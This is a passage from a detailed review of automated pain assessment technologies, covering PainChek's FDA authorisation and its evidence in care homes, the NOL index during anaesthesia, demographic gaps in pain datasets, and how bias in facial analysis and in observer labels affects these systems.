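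Hand scoring does not solve the problem for someone whose face is paralysed. If none of the nine facial items can apply, the resident can score at most 33, but the category boundaries stay the same. Edith's 7 points from the carer would still put her in the mild pain category. But a resident who got 5 points from the carer, and would have shown 2 facial movements before a stroke, would be rated as having no pain instead of mild pain.

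### What the American regulator decided

In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised PainChek Adult through its "De Novo" route, for devices with no comparable product already on the market (FDA, 2025). The FDA created a new category, "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults", and put it in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Regulators in Australia, Europe and Canada had cleared the app years earlier as a Class I device, the lowest risk class.

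The authorisation covers non-verbal nursing home residents diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia. Trained doctors, nurses, nursing assistants, psychologists and therapists may use the app, and it is available only on prescription. Staff may use it to inform their judgement but not as a diagnosis by itself.

The FDA names two harms. A score that is too high can lead to inappropriate treatment, and one that is too low can leave pain untreated. Either can happen because the software fails or because someone uses the app wrongly or misreads the result. To control these risks, the FDA requires the maker of any such product to:

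- test it on the intended patients under realistic conditions, and report its accuracy and test-retest reliability against a relevant clinical reference;
- document the software, including its inputs, outputs and possible hazards;
- show that the intended users can work the device and understand its output from the instructions alone;
- describe in the labelling the study and its results, the people whose data trained the algorithm, the groups for whom it may not work, and the risks of misreading the output.

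The labelling rule is useful because it requires the company to publish its weak results along with its strong ones. PainChek's *European Patent announcement* describes the American study as showing strong agreement with the Abbey scale. Readers can check this against the labelling, which includes the missed target for mild pain and the 25% repeat rate for severe pain.

The order sets no minimum accuracy or reliability, and it does not require evidence that residents receive better pain treatment when their carers use the software. A competitor could therefore enter the category by submitting its own notification to the FDA with a similar comparison against an observer scale.

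Adjunct status offers less protection with PainChek than with a blood test. A clinician can weigh a blood result against what they see at the bedside, but most of the PainChek score is a tally of what the user has just seen there. If a tired carer fails to notice that Edith is guarding her hip, the app gives a low score that matches the carer's own impression. The app works best as a safeguard when a second person, who has not filled in the checklist, also looks at the resident.

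### Falls, drugs and pain relief

Brett and Severn found that, by 2023, every study of the app had been conducted by people at the company or funded by it. Each study had fewer than 40 participants and compared the app with the Abbey scale. None measured whether the app improved pain management, and the reviewers found no evidence on safety or cost-effectiveness. An Australian case study had valued the app's health benefits at $1.4 billion over ten years, but it assumed that the app would reduce years lost to disability by 5% among people with moderate pain, which a trial would need to test.

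The most detailed account of outcomes since then comes from a single English care home belonging to Orchard Care Homes. *Clinical impact of a multifaceted intervention aimed at decreasing distress in people with dementia* (Baird, Miller and colleagues, 2023) compared April to September 2020 with the same months of 2021. The home introduced PainChek in January 2021. Episodes of distress fell from 14.5 to 10.6 per resident, use of regular pain relief rose from 21.7% to 48.1%, and antipsychotic use fell from 76.3% to 56.3%.

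The rise in pain relief would be expected if the app had revealed untreated pain. But the programme also involved more staff, meaningful activities, time outdoors, treatment for constipation and regular medication reviews by a new team that aimed to cut psychiatric drugs. Any of these could explain the results, and there was no control group. Only 24 people took part, with at most 18 at a time, so the fall in antipsychotics amounts to three or four residents. Some people moved in or left between the two periods, and the first period fell in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Two of the four researchers worked for Orchard and one for PainChek.

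The change looked smaller across more homes. CQC, which regulates care in England, reports that antipsychotic use fell by 10% after Orchard extended the app to all 23 of its homes. This is also a before-and-after comparison, and Orchard was working to reduce unnecessary medication at the same time.

Scotland's care regulator ran a pilot in 21 services, but the published figures for falls differ. UKAuthority's *Scots may soon have a national pain support app* reports a 75% reduction after 12 weeks, FutureScot's *Digital pain assessment tool gets thumbs up from social care professionals* reports 42% over six months, and PainChek's *Stop the cascade* reports 40%. These figures may refer to different periods or groups of homes. Accounts of the first phase also differ, with the regulator reporting four homes and UKAuthority six. A handful of homes has so few falls that one unsteady resident arriving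 or leaving can noticeably change the percentage.

The Care Inspectorate's *Digital social care*, the regulator's account of the pilot, reports that the services had no documented pain assessments beforehand. The pilot therefore compared PainChek with no recorded assessment, and a paper scale used as regularly might have helped as much. The report also notes that many services lacked the leadership, capacity or digital equipment to take part, so those that did were probably better run or more motivated than average. Edinburgh Napier University evaluated the pilot, which makes its results more independent than the company's own, but there was no comparison group.

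The largest figures come from a consultancy, Casson Consulting, which compared falls and hospital admissions at three care providers, with more than 1,100 residents in total, in the six months before and the six months after they adopted the app. Care England's *New research reveals PainChek AI powered pain assessment delivers measurable financial returns* reports reductions of "up to" 48% in falls and 50% in hospital admissions. "Up to" normally refers to the best result, so the average reduction could be much smaller. Homes also often adopt a new tool after a few bad months, when falls would tend to drop back towards their usual level even without the tool.

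It is unclear whether painkiller use should rise or fall. In Orchard's programme in England, more residents received regular pain relief, while the company behind PainChek counts a 25% reduction in painkillers in the Scottish pilot as a benefit. Both could be good outcomes if the English residents had been undertreated and the Scottish ones overtreated. But without a trustworthy measure of pain before and after, a change in prescribing cannot show whether residents are in less pain.

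Brett and Severn list a clinical trial that would measure some of these outcomes more directly. It was to follow about 200 patients on geriatric wards in Australia and record falls, painkiller use, delirium and length of stay. The trial uses a later version of the app, PainChek Universal, which also lets people who can still speak rate their own pain.

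## Patients under general anaesthesia: the NOL index

A patient under general anaesthesia cannot speak or grimace, and cannot move at all after a muscle relaxant, so an observer has even fewer signs to assess than PainChek has with nursing home residents. The anaesthetist must still decide how much opioid to give. Too little allows a stress response to the surgery, while too much can lower blood pressure and slow breathing. Most anaesthetists judge the dose from pulse and blood pressure. The Israeli company Medasense sells a monitor, the PMD-200, that is supposed to react more specifically to the surgery than they do.

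### From a finger probe to a number

The FDA's review summary, *De Novo Classification Request for PMD-200*, describes a finger probe with four sensors, which record the pulse wave, skin conductance, temperature and movement. Only the first two are used to calculate the score. Van der Wal, Meijer and colleagues explain in *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor* (2023) that the other two only guard against poor signals.

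Nociception speeds up the heart, makes the skin sweat, and narrows the blood vessels in the finger, which flattens the pulse wave. The software measures these responses and how fast they are changing. A random forest, which PainMonit's researchers also used, converts these measurements into a Nociception Level (NOL) from 0 to 100. As the operation goes on, the algorithm gives more weight to that patient's responses so far.

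A NOL above 25 for more than a minute suggests that the patient needs more painkiller, but how far it rises does not indicate how much to give. The FDA also warns that the index cannot predict the next cut, so patients should receive some painkiller even when the reading is low.

### A label that leaves out felt pain

Ben-Israel, Kliger and colleagues developed the index on 25 surgical patients (*Monitoring the nociception level*, 2013). Their reference label, the combined index of stimulus and analgesia (CISA), combines the strength of the stimulus with the estimated concentration of opioid in the patient's body. If a surgeon makes the same cut in two patients, the one with less opioid gets the higher label. Clinicians later annotated thousands of recorded samples for stimulus and painkiller, and Medasense used these samples to train the algorithm.

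CISA is a stimulus label like BioVid's, adjusted for the drug. It does not measure felt pain, so it suits an unconscious person, who has nociception but no pain to report. The FDA, less carefully, calls the product a "pain measurement device" and describes a score of 100 as "extreme pain/nociceptive response".

The opioid concentration used in the label is estimated from the doses given, not measured. *Reduced postoperative pain in patients receiving nociception monitor guided analgesia* (Fuica, Krochek and colleagues, 2022) cites at least a 30-fold variation in blood concentration between patients after a standard dose. A patient who clears the drug unusually fast will therefore get labels that are too low.

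The ranking of stimuli is also partly circular. Researchers count intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube into the windpipe, as harsher than a skin incision because suppressing the body's response to it takes more opioid. An index based on bodily responses is therefore more likely to reproduce that ranking.

### Intubation, incision and quiet moments

Broens (2020), in *Monitoring anesthesia*, reprints a 2015 test by Chris Martini and colleagues on 72 surgical patients in Leiden. Each patient received one of six levels of remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, from none to a high dose. On average, the index rose by 18 points after intubation and 8 after incision, and fell by 1 during a quiet minute. Unlike pulse and blood pressure, it distinguished all three situations.

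The change in the index distinguished intubation and incision from quiet minutes with an area under the curve of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the change in heart rate and 0.78 for the change in blood pressure. Another advantage is that the index did not fall as the remifentanil dose rose when nobody was touching the patient, whereas heart rate and blood pressure did.

However, anaesthetists act on the reading itself, not on the change in it. The reading after the stimulus had an area under the curve of only 0.82, and Martini and colleagues suggested a cutoff of 16, not 25. They used an earlier version of the monitor and averaged up to three minutes of readings, which may have lowered the peaks.

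Medasense trained, verified and validated the PMD-200's algorithm on separate recordings, all from adults under general anaesthesia. The algorithm met every target in the FDA's file. These included an area under the curve, sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.85, and a best cutoff within three points of 25. During periods without a painful stimulus, 97.7% of readings had to be below 25.

The company also tested the index on data from 500 patients at hospitals in Canada, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. The table gives some results for distinguishing painful from harmless stimuli.

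| Group | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.97 | 92% | 93% |
| Men | 0.96 | 90% | 91% |
| Under 65 | 0.96 | 90% | 94% |
| Over 65 | 0.95 | 91% | 93% |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.98 | 90% | 97% |
| Given remifentanil | 0.97 | 92% | 92% |
| Given fentanyl | 0.96 | 94% | 90% |

The results are high and very similar across groups. But the task resembles telling BioVid's hottest level from rest, because it compares marked events with moments when little was happening. For most of an operation, though, surgeons are pulling, stretching and cauterising tissue, and the anaesthetist has to judge whether the painkiller is still enough.

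In a small study of brain surgery, the NOL separated incision from baseline less clearly. *A novel non-invasive nociceptive monitoring approach fit for intracerebral surgery* reports an average NOL of 20.6 at baseline and 26.4 at incision in 35 patients, with wide variation around both. If the readings followed a bell curve, about a third of the baseline readings would be above 25 and nearly half of the incision readings would be below it. Some of the low incision readings may have been correct, since surgeons often numb the scalp first.

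### What happened when anaesthetists acted on the index

In a randomised trial, anaesthetists can use the index to guide their use of painkillers, and patients, who cannot report pain during the operation, can rate their pain after waking. These ratings can show whether the index led to better decisions, even if it does not measure pain. None of the other systems described so far has a published trial of this kind.

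*Reduced postoperative pain using Nociception Level-guided fentanyl dosing during sevoflurane anaesthesia* (Meijer, Honing and colleagues, 2020) reports SOLAR, the first of the two trials in the FDA's file. The researchers randomly assigned 50 patients having abdominal surgery at two Dutch hospitals to two groups. All 50 wore the probe. In one group, the anaesthetist could see the index and gave fentanyl whenever it stayed above 25 for a minute, then waited 5 to 10 minutes before reassessing. In the other, the screen was hidden and the anaesthetist relied on pulse and blood pressure. After surgery, nurses who did not know which group each patient was in asked patients to rate their pain every 15 minutes for 90 minutes.

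Fuica and colleagues ran the second trial, Abdomi-NOL, in Jerusalem with a similar design. A later trial, published in 2023, also tested fentanyl dosing in major abdominal surgery but does not appear in the FDA's file. The table compares all three. Pain scores run from 0 to 10, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Trial | Patients | Fentanyl, index group and routine care | Pain after waking, index group and routine care | Difference in pain |
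|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR | 50 | 6.4 and 6.0 µg/kg | 3.2 and 4.8 | 1.6 lower (0.5 to 2.7 lower) |
| Abdomi-NOL | 75 | 291 and 273 µg | 3.0 and 5.0 | 1.3 lower (0.3 to 2.3 lower) |
| 2023 trial | 72 | 500 and 300 µg | 4.1 and 4.0 | 0.1 higher (1.4 lower to 1.6 higher) |

In Abdomi-NOL, the difference rose to 1.5 points after adjustment for the larger share of women in the index group. Van der Wal and colleagues pooled the two trials and also found a 1.5-point difference. In the pooled data, severe pain affected 3 of 61 patients in the index group and 11 of 64 in routine care. This is a worthwhile benefit, but the pooled analysis covers the same 125 people as the trials, so it makes the estimate more precise without independently confirming it.

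Abdomi-NOL is the weaker of the two trials. It was designed to detect a difference of two points and found a smaller one. The analysis leaves out 20 of the 95 randomised patients, ten of them because the researchers later found that they had chronic pain or took psychoactive drugs. The researchers think this made little difference because the exclusions were similar in both groups, but with 75 patients left, a few unusual ones could noticeably change the result. At least one author worked for Medasense.

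Both groups in each trial received about the same total dose of fentanyl, so a higher dose in the index group cannot explain the difference between them. Both teams suggest that the index improved the timing of doses. In SOLAR, the dose also varied more between patients in the index group, which is consistent with each patient receiving what they needed.

Abdomi-NOL provides little direct evidence that better control of nociception reduced the pain. Better control should have shown up in the index, but patients in the index group had 1.57 episodes per hour in which the NOL stayed above 25 for at least a minute, compared with 1.96 in routine care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average NOL was no lower either.

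A trial of the index also tests its dosing rule. In SOLAR, anaesthetists in the index group had to wait and reassess after each dose, while those in routine care had no such schedule, so some of the benefit could come from waiting and reassessing. Comparing the index with an equally strict rule based on pulse and blood pressure would separate the effect of the index from that of the rule.

### The trial that found no difference

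The 2023 trial was meant to enrol up to 144 patients but stopped after 72 because a benefit had become unlikely. The anaesthetists acted on the index. Patients in the index group spent 14 fewer minutes with a NOL above 25 and received much more fentanyl, but they reported the same amount of pain in the first hour after waking.

Patients whose anaesthesia was guided by the NOL index needed only 3.3 mg of morphine in the recovery room, compared with 7.7 mg in routine care. The extra morphine may have brought the routine-care patients down to the same pain score. But by the usual conversion, in which 100 µg of fentanyl counts as about 10 mg of morphine, the extra fentanyl given to the NOL patients in the operating theatre far outweighed the morphine saved, so their total opioid dose was higher.

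The confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 1.4 points, so the three trials do not flatly contradict each other. Together they suggest that 1.5 points is an optimistic estimate of the benefit.

In most trials with other opioids, using the index lowered doses but did not reduce pain. The review *Does nociception monitor-guided anesthesia affect opioid consumption* describes a Leiden trial of 80 patients in which using the index reduced remifentanil by 28%, but pain afterwards did not differ significantly. In *Influence of Nociception Level Monitor (NOL)-Guided Analgesic Delivery on Perioperative Course*, a trial of 58 patients having breast surgery, the index group received less opioid, but the groups did not differ in nausea, readiness to leave the recovery room or lasting pain after the operation.

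In *Does nociception level index-guided opioid administration reduce intraoperative opioid consumption*, Karakaya (2024) pooled nine trials with 519 patients and found no evidence that NOL guidance reduced overall opioid use during surgery. The results varied greatly, partly because the trials used different opioids. The average effect is also hard to interpret because a good monitor should raise the dose for some patients and lower it for others.

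The widest comparison is *Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (Snoek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024), which covers 38 trials, 3,412 patients and five types of monitor, including the NOL. It found limited clinical benefit for patients in outcomes such as pain and nausea. Two of its four authors, Albert Dahan and Martijn Boon, had also worked on SOLAR, so bias against the NOL is unlikely to explain the finding.

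The evidence on harm is limited but reassuring. Neither trial in the FDA's file recorded an injury from the device. In Abdomi-NOL, though, the index group had more episodes of severely low blood pressure, at 0.33 per hour compared with 0.10. The difference was on the border of statistical significance, and Fuica and colleagues do not consider it clinically meaningful. The FDA lists a "clinically relevant reduction in inadequate anesthesia events", a category that includes low blood pressure, as a probable benefit, but neither SOLAR nor Abdomi-NOL showed such a reduction.

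The evidence on the stress response is also mixed. In SOLAR, stress hormones rose less in the index group. However, *Effect of NOciception Level-Directed analgesic management on Opioid usage* (Kadoya, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) cites a study suggesting that dosing by the index might increase the stress response. Kadoya, Tanaka and colleagues designed a trial of 54 patients to examine this.

The FDA authorised the PMD-200 as an adjunct for adults under general anaesthesia and placed it in Class II. The FDA's rules for similar monitors resemble those it later set for PainChek's category, and neither set of rules requires a trial like SOLAR. The monitor rules do require makers who use machine learning to test on data kept separate from the training data.

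### Why the result does not carry over to awake patients

Anaesthesia removes many of the things besides nociception that make the heart race or the fingers sweat. The patient is not frightened, talking or trying to sit up, and a ventilator usually controls the breathing. Pulse and blood pressure can still change for other reasons, and *Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* lists gas pumped into the abdomen, the patient's position, blood loss and drugs. But the anaesthetist is present throughout and usually knows when these occur.

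In an awake patient, fear, effort and speech all affect the signals that make up the index. When a patient sits up in bed to answer a nurse's question, her breathing changes and her heart speeds up, whether or not she is in pain. The algorithm's training data included no such moments. Its threshold of 25 separates painful stimuli from periods without stimulation in unconscious patients, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold to distinguish pain from conversation in patients who are awake.

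In the brain surgery study, average NOL was highest, at 55.4, when the team removed the breathing tube, compared with 40.8 at intubation. Removing the tube irritates the throat, but patients are also waking up, coughing and starting to breathe for themselves, and the reading cannot separate these effects.

On the other side, Broens cites an experiment in which the same combination of signals distinguished three intensities of heat in awake volunteers, and concludes that the index performs equally well in awake and anaesthetised people. That conclusion goes too far, because the volunteers received timed heat in a laboratory, the same favourable conditions as in BioVid, and PainMonit's clinic results show that a good laboratory score guarantees little. Broens also notes that measures of heart rhythm work better under anaesthesia than in awake people.

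A related monitor, the surgical pleth index, also uses the pulse wave. *Performance of the nasal photoplethysmographic index as an analgesic index during surgery* cites a study in which the surgical pleth index was not useful for assessing pain in conscious patients.

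## Who is in the data: cohort size, age, sex and skin tone

The NOL index was tested on 500 patients, enough for separate results by sex and age. The datasets behind pain recognition in awake people are much smaller, and some give little information about who took part. The table lists the main ones, including MIntPAIN, in which healthy volunteers received electric shocks; a dataset of newborns from Tampa, Florida; and two datasets that include older people, from the University of Regina in Canada and the SILVER-Pain project in Massachusetts.

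| Dataset | People | Age | Health | Source of pain | Reference label | Ethnicity reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioVid | 90 | 18–65 | Healthy | Heat | Stimulus | No |
| X-ITE | 134 | 18–50 | Healthy | Heat, electric shock | Stimulus | No figures found |
| MIntPAIN | 20 | 22–42 | Healthy | Electric shock | Stimulus | No |
| AI4Pain | 65 | Not given | Healthy | Electric shock | Stimulus | No |
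| PainMonit, laboratory | 52 | Average 27 | Healthy | Heat | Stimulus, self-report | No figures found |
| PainMonit, clinic | 49 | Average 42 | Chronic arm and neck pain | Therapist's pressure | Self-report | No figures found |
| UNBC-McMaster, public part | 25 | Not given | Sore shoulder | Moving the arm | Facial coding, self-report | Only for the full 129 |
| EmoPain, first version | 22 patients, 28 healthy | Averages 50 and 37 | Chronic low back pain, or healthy | Exercise movements | Mostly observers | For the patients |
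| US cancer study | 29 | Adults | Cancer or tumour | The illness | Self-report | Skin tone only |
| Tampa newborns | 58 | Born at 27–41 weeks | Intensive care | Needles, surgery | Nurses' scores | Yes |
| Regina | 102 | Average 79 | With and without dementia | Physiotherapy movements | Facial coding, observers | Too limited to compare groups |
| SILVER-Pain | Not given | A younger and an older group | Not given | Experimental pain | Self-report | Not on its public page |

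*A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) points out that BioVid includes no one older than 65, the age from which pain becomes a particularly pressing problem. According to *SynPAIN*, the average age in long-term care is above 83.

### Frames do not replace people

The public part of the shoulder archive has about 1,936 frames of each of its 25 people, so it holds far less independent information than its 48,398 frames suggest. Statisticians estimate how much with this formula:

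effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of frames, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two frames of the same person. With a ρ of only 0.1, the archive's frames are equivalent to about 250 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 50, and if the model is always right about some people and always wrong about others, they are equivalent to 25. A high correlation is realistic, since the cancer study's face model gave nearly the same answer throughout for many patients.

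### Nine out of ten

Even when researchers count people, a small group leaves a wide range of possible accuracies. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p observed in n people, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a system classifies 45 of 50 patients correctly, which is 90%. The middle of the interval is 0.871 and its half-width 0.085, so the true accuracy plausibly lies between 79% and 96%. If the system classifies 9 of 10 patients correctly, the accuracy is still 90%, but the middle is 0.789 and the half-width 0.193, which gives 60% to 98%. (A simpler textbook formula would put the upper limit at 109%, which is why the Wilson method is better for small groups.)

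Suppose 10 of the 50 patients are Black, and the system is right about 9 of them and 36 of the other 40. A manufacturer could truthfully report 90% accuracy in both groups. But the system might be right about only 60% of Black patients in general, and this test would have had little chance of revealing it. Small groups cannot prove unfairness either. If the system had been right about 7 of the 10, the interval would run from 40% to 89%, almost reaching the other group's 90%.

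If the true accuracies were 90% in one group and 70% in another, researchers would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the accuracies were 90% and 80%, they would need about 200 in each. None of the datasets in the table reports 60 people from any ethnic minority.

### Newborns

Studies of newborns have paid more attention to race than studies of adults have, but their groups are very small. *Automatic Infants’ Pain Assessment by Dynamic Facial Representation* examines the effects of race, sex and gestational age in 31 babies who were white, Black or Asian. Three equal racial groups would have about ten babies each, so the result for each group would have, at best, a confidence interval about as wide as the one for 9 out of 10.

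The Tampa collection has videos, crying sounds and vital signs from babies in intensive care. Salekin, Zamzmi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal neonatal procedural and postoperative pain assessment dataset*, count 58 babies: 36 filmed during procedures such as heel pricks, 9 filmed after surgery, and 13 who wore a sensor for oxygen in the brain. Three babies are in both filmed groups and four are in both the procedure and sensor groups, so there are probably about 51 different babies.

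Salekin and colleagues also list "White" and "Caucasian" as separate races. These two account for 40 of the 55 entries that give a race, and the rest are 11 Black and 4 Asian. The surgical group has two Black babies and no Asian ones, so it can't be used to test whether a system recognises pain after surgery equally well across races. The researchers left out babies who were too sick or unstable, whose pain may be the hardest to recognise.

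Larger cohorts are possible. *Video-Based versus On-Site Neonatal Pain Assessment in Neonatal Intensive Care Units* covers 598 newborns and ten kinds of procedure, though all the babies were at one children's hospital in eastern China.

*Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* (Dhamaniya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 49 babies aged one to three days. The dataset covers a heel prick as well as a puff of air, rubbing of the heel and a move to another crib, so researchers can check whether a system confuses pain with other kinds of upset. The paper's method estimates the pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin of the forehead. Skin tone could plausibly affect this measurement, so a fair test would need babies with a wide range of skin tones.

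### Older faces and dementia

Most software has to locate points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, before it can measure a frown. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested seven programs that locate these points. They used the Regina recordings, which show older people resting on a bed and then moving with a physiotherapist's help. They chose eight front-view pictures of each of 86 people, 44 cognitively healthy and 42 with dementia, and marked 68 points on every picture by hand. They counted a program as successful on a picture if its typical error was no more than 5% of the face's diagonal.

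All seven programs did worse on people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points. On average, they succeeded on 80% of the pictures of healthy people and 64% of the pictures of people with dementia. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose, where much of the expression of pain shows, than around the jaw and brows. All the programs tested on side views did poorly in both groups, which matters for residents who lie with their heads turned.

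Asgarian and colleagues then retrained four of the programs on pictures from the Regina recordings and always tested them on people who were not in the training data.

| Program | Healthy, before | Dementia, before | Healthy, after | Dementia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| FAN | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |

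Retraining shrank the gap between the groups from 20 points to 6 for FAN and from 16 to 10 for AAM, but the gap grew for the other two programs. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that retraining helps both groups but cannot reduce the gap. Even after retraining, FAN failed about two and a half times as often on people with dementia (9.8% of pictures against 4.0%). The statistical tests treated the eight pictures of each person as independent, so they overstate how certain the remaining gaps are.

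Dementia itself may not be the cause. In the part of the Regina dataset with pain codes, the people with severe dementia were on average seven years older than the others. The programs were also trained mainly on web photographs, many showing children and young people who looked happy or neutral. In an earlier study of the Regina recordings by Taati and colleagues, summarised by Prkachin and Hammal, programs that detect action units performed equally on people with and without dementia, possibly because they performed badly on both groups.

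The gap is probably not due to older people showing less pain. *Age Differences in Thermal Pain Responses* (Shackleton, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) found similar verbal and nonverbal responses to heat in younger and older adults. Prkachin and Hammal cite a study in which people with dementia reacted to pain more strongly than people without dementia.

Training a model on the kind of people it will assess can work. Prkachin and Hammal describe a model by Rezaei and colleagues that was trained on both the shoulder archive and the Regina recordings. It compares each picture with a reference picture of the same person, so that permanent wrinkles affect the result less. Measured against facial coding, its area under the curve was 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without. Researchers have since tried it on 65 cognitively healthy older adults and, according to *SynPAIN*, are evaluating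 it in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan. The Regina videos are not public, so other groups cannot train on them.

SILVER-Pain should help with that, since anyone can download its body signals and pain ratings, and researchers can apply for the heat-sensing and depth videos. But the younger group wore an Empatica E4 wristband and the older group a newer model, the EmbracePlus (*SILVER-Pain Dataset*, 2026). If a system does worse on the older group, the cause could be age or the wristband. Recording some younger people with the EmbracePlus would help separate the two.

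### Skin tone, ethnicity and sex

When Ordun and colleagues presented their cancer recordings, they checked earlier datasets and found that there were no published ethnicity figures for BioVid or MIntPAIN, and that 18 of EmoPain's 22 patients were white. At least 17 of the 129 people in the full shoulder study were not white. If the public part has the same mixture, it includes about three people who were not white.

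Ordun and colleagues planned 16 groups of seven patients, one for each combination of four pain levels, two sexes and lighter or darker skin. When they published, only the group of lighter-skinned men without pain was full, and four groups were empty. The study included only three darker-skinned women, all with severe pain, so a model trained on these recordings could learn to associate darker-skinned women with severe pain. Ordun and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing skin tone into two categories may be too crude, and that critics object to using the skin scale as a stand-in for ethnicity.

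Because real recordings are limited, the strongest sign of unequal performance comes from artificial faces. *SynPAIN* has 10,710 computer-generated pictures, roughly balanced across five ethnic groups, both sexes and two age groups. The facial coding program FaceReader failed to find a face in 11.4% of the pictures of Black people and 1.0% of those of white people. In pictures showing pain, the failure rates were 29.9% and 3.6%, respectively. The program also failed more often on old faces (6.8%) than on young ones (1.2%).

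An image generator may draw some groups less realistically than others, or give them more extreme expressions, so these rates may not apply to real patients. But the difference is large enough to justify repeating the test with photographs. When a program finds no face, staff can see that it has failed, which is safer than a wrong score, but they would then have to assess some patients by hand more often than others.

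*SynPAIN* also tested the model by Rezaei and colleagues on these pictures. Its area under the curve was 0.75 for women and 0.67 for men, and ranged from 0.67 to 0.72 across the five ethnic groups. The original evaluation on real people had found little difference between the sexes. The coded part of the Regina dataset has 74 women and 21 men, so the model was trained on few older men, and the original evaluation had few in whom a problem could have shown up.

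### PainChek's claim about race

The user guide for the PainChek app states that "core facial expressions of pain are consistent across racial and ethnic groups". PainChek bases this claim on its American study and on published research, but admits that the study's participants were less diverse than the American population. It also reports that race, ethnicity, age and gender did not affect the results. Four of the study's five nursing homes were in Iowa. If a minority group made up a tenth of the 103 residents, a result for that group would have an interval about as wide as the one calculated above for 9 out of 10.

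The claim about expression is plausible, because past research has consistently found the same core movements across ages and kinds of pain. But Prkachin and Hammal warn that existing systems are based on data from a limited range of ethnic groups and regions of the world, and in 2021 they knew of no work on how automatic detection varies between racial groups.

Even if everyone grimaces the same way, software may detect the grimace better in some people than in others. FaceReader's failures are an example, although PainChek uses different software. People may also judge the same grimace differently, and Prkachin and Hammal cite ample research showing that a person's skin colour affects how much pain others see in them. This matters for PainChek because carers supply about three-quarters of the average score.

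The comparison with the Abbey Pain Scale could not have revealed this bias, because two raters who both underestimate Black residents' pain still agree. A study could therefore find that race did not affect agreement even if staff noticed less of Black residents' pain.

### How bias enters the labels

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients are all in the same pain and make the same expressions, but observers see pain in 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black ones. A neural network trained on pictures of these patients, with the observers' judgements as labels, can detect skin colour, so it can learn to reproduce the difference. It could match the labels perfectly in both groups while missing pain in 20% of the white patients and 40% of the Black ones. Adding more patients labelled the same way would only make the model reproduce the bias more exactly.

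A model that receives only action units has no information about skin colour, so for the same expression it would learn the average of the two groups and recognise pain about 70% of the time in each. That would remove the difference between the groups but still understate everyone's pain. Atee and colleagues' argument that automating facial coding addresses observer bias therefore has some merit, as long as the software measures the movements equally well on every face. FACS coding also leaves less room for bias than a general impression of pain, because coders record muscle movements, though they still judge how strong each one is.

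For newborns, observer labels are hard to avoid. Dhamaniya and colleagues argue for automation partly because carers' background, gender and culture influence their judgements. But nurses labelled the Tampa collection, so a model trained on it would learn from the same kind of judgement.

Self-report removes the observer, but groups may also differ in how they rate pain. Prkachin and Hammal note that men routinely report less pain than women, which could reflect a real difference in sensitivity or the expectation that men should endure pain. Suppose a man and a woman in the same pain give ratings of 4 and 6, and the researchers count 5 or more as pain. His face is labelled "no pain" in the training data, and a network that can detect sex may learn to discount men's expressions. BioVid's stimulus labels could be biased in a similar way, since men who feel they ought to endure more may set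 themselves a more painful level 4.

There is little research on race and self-reported pain. In *Race-Related Differences Between and Within Sex to Experimental Thermal Pain*, Moss, Wright and colleagues (2021) compared heat pain in 12 Black and 12 white adults. They also divided participants by sex, leaving an average of six people per group. They present the work as an exploratory pilot, and the groups are too small to settle whether ratings differ.

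Researchers could check for observer bias by collecting observers' ratings and patients' own ratings for the same people. If observers' ratings fall further below patients' own for Black patients than for white patients, the observers' ratings are probably biased, unless the two groups use the rating scale differently. The shoulder archive has both kinds of rating, but it includes perhaps three people who are not white, too few for this comparison.

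## What can go wrong in care settings

A wrong pain score harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, or fails to act because of it. Researchers have documented many wrong scores but very little resulting harm. The two NOL trials in the FDA's file recorded no injury from the device, and the Canadian reviewers of PainChek found no evidence about its safety. As far as published studies show, most other systems have never guided anyone's treatment. Concern about harm therefore rests mostly on the systems' known errors and on experience with other medical software.

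### Missed pain and false alarms

A score that is too low can lead staff to delay or withhold a painkiller, and the mistake may last for days if the patient cannot speak to correct it. A score that is too high can lead staff to give an opioid the patient does not need, which may cause drowsiness, constipation, slow breathing or, in older people, confusion and falls. If a resident with dementia is restless because of an infection, a painkiller may quiet her and hide the infection without treating it. The FDA named both kinds of error as risks when it authorised PainChek.

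The number of false alarms depends on how common pain is. Suppose a ward has 100 patients, 20 of them in significant pain, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. It raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It also raises a false alarm for 16 of the 80 patients who are not in significant pain. The table repeats the calculation for a ward where only 5 patients are in significant pain.

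| | 20 of 100 in pain | 5 of 100 in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 16 | 4 |
| False alarms | 16 | 19 |
| Patients in pain whom the software misses | 4 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 17% |

The software is equally good on both wards, but on the second, a nurse who answers every alarm finds pain about one time in six. For half the alarms there to be correct, specificity would have to be about 96%.

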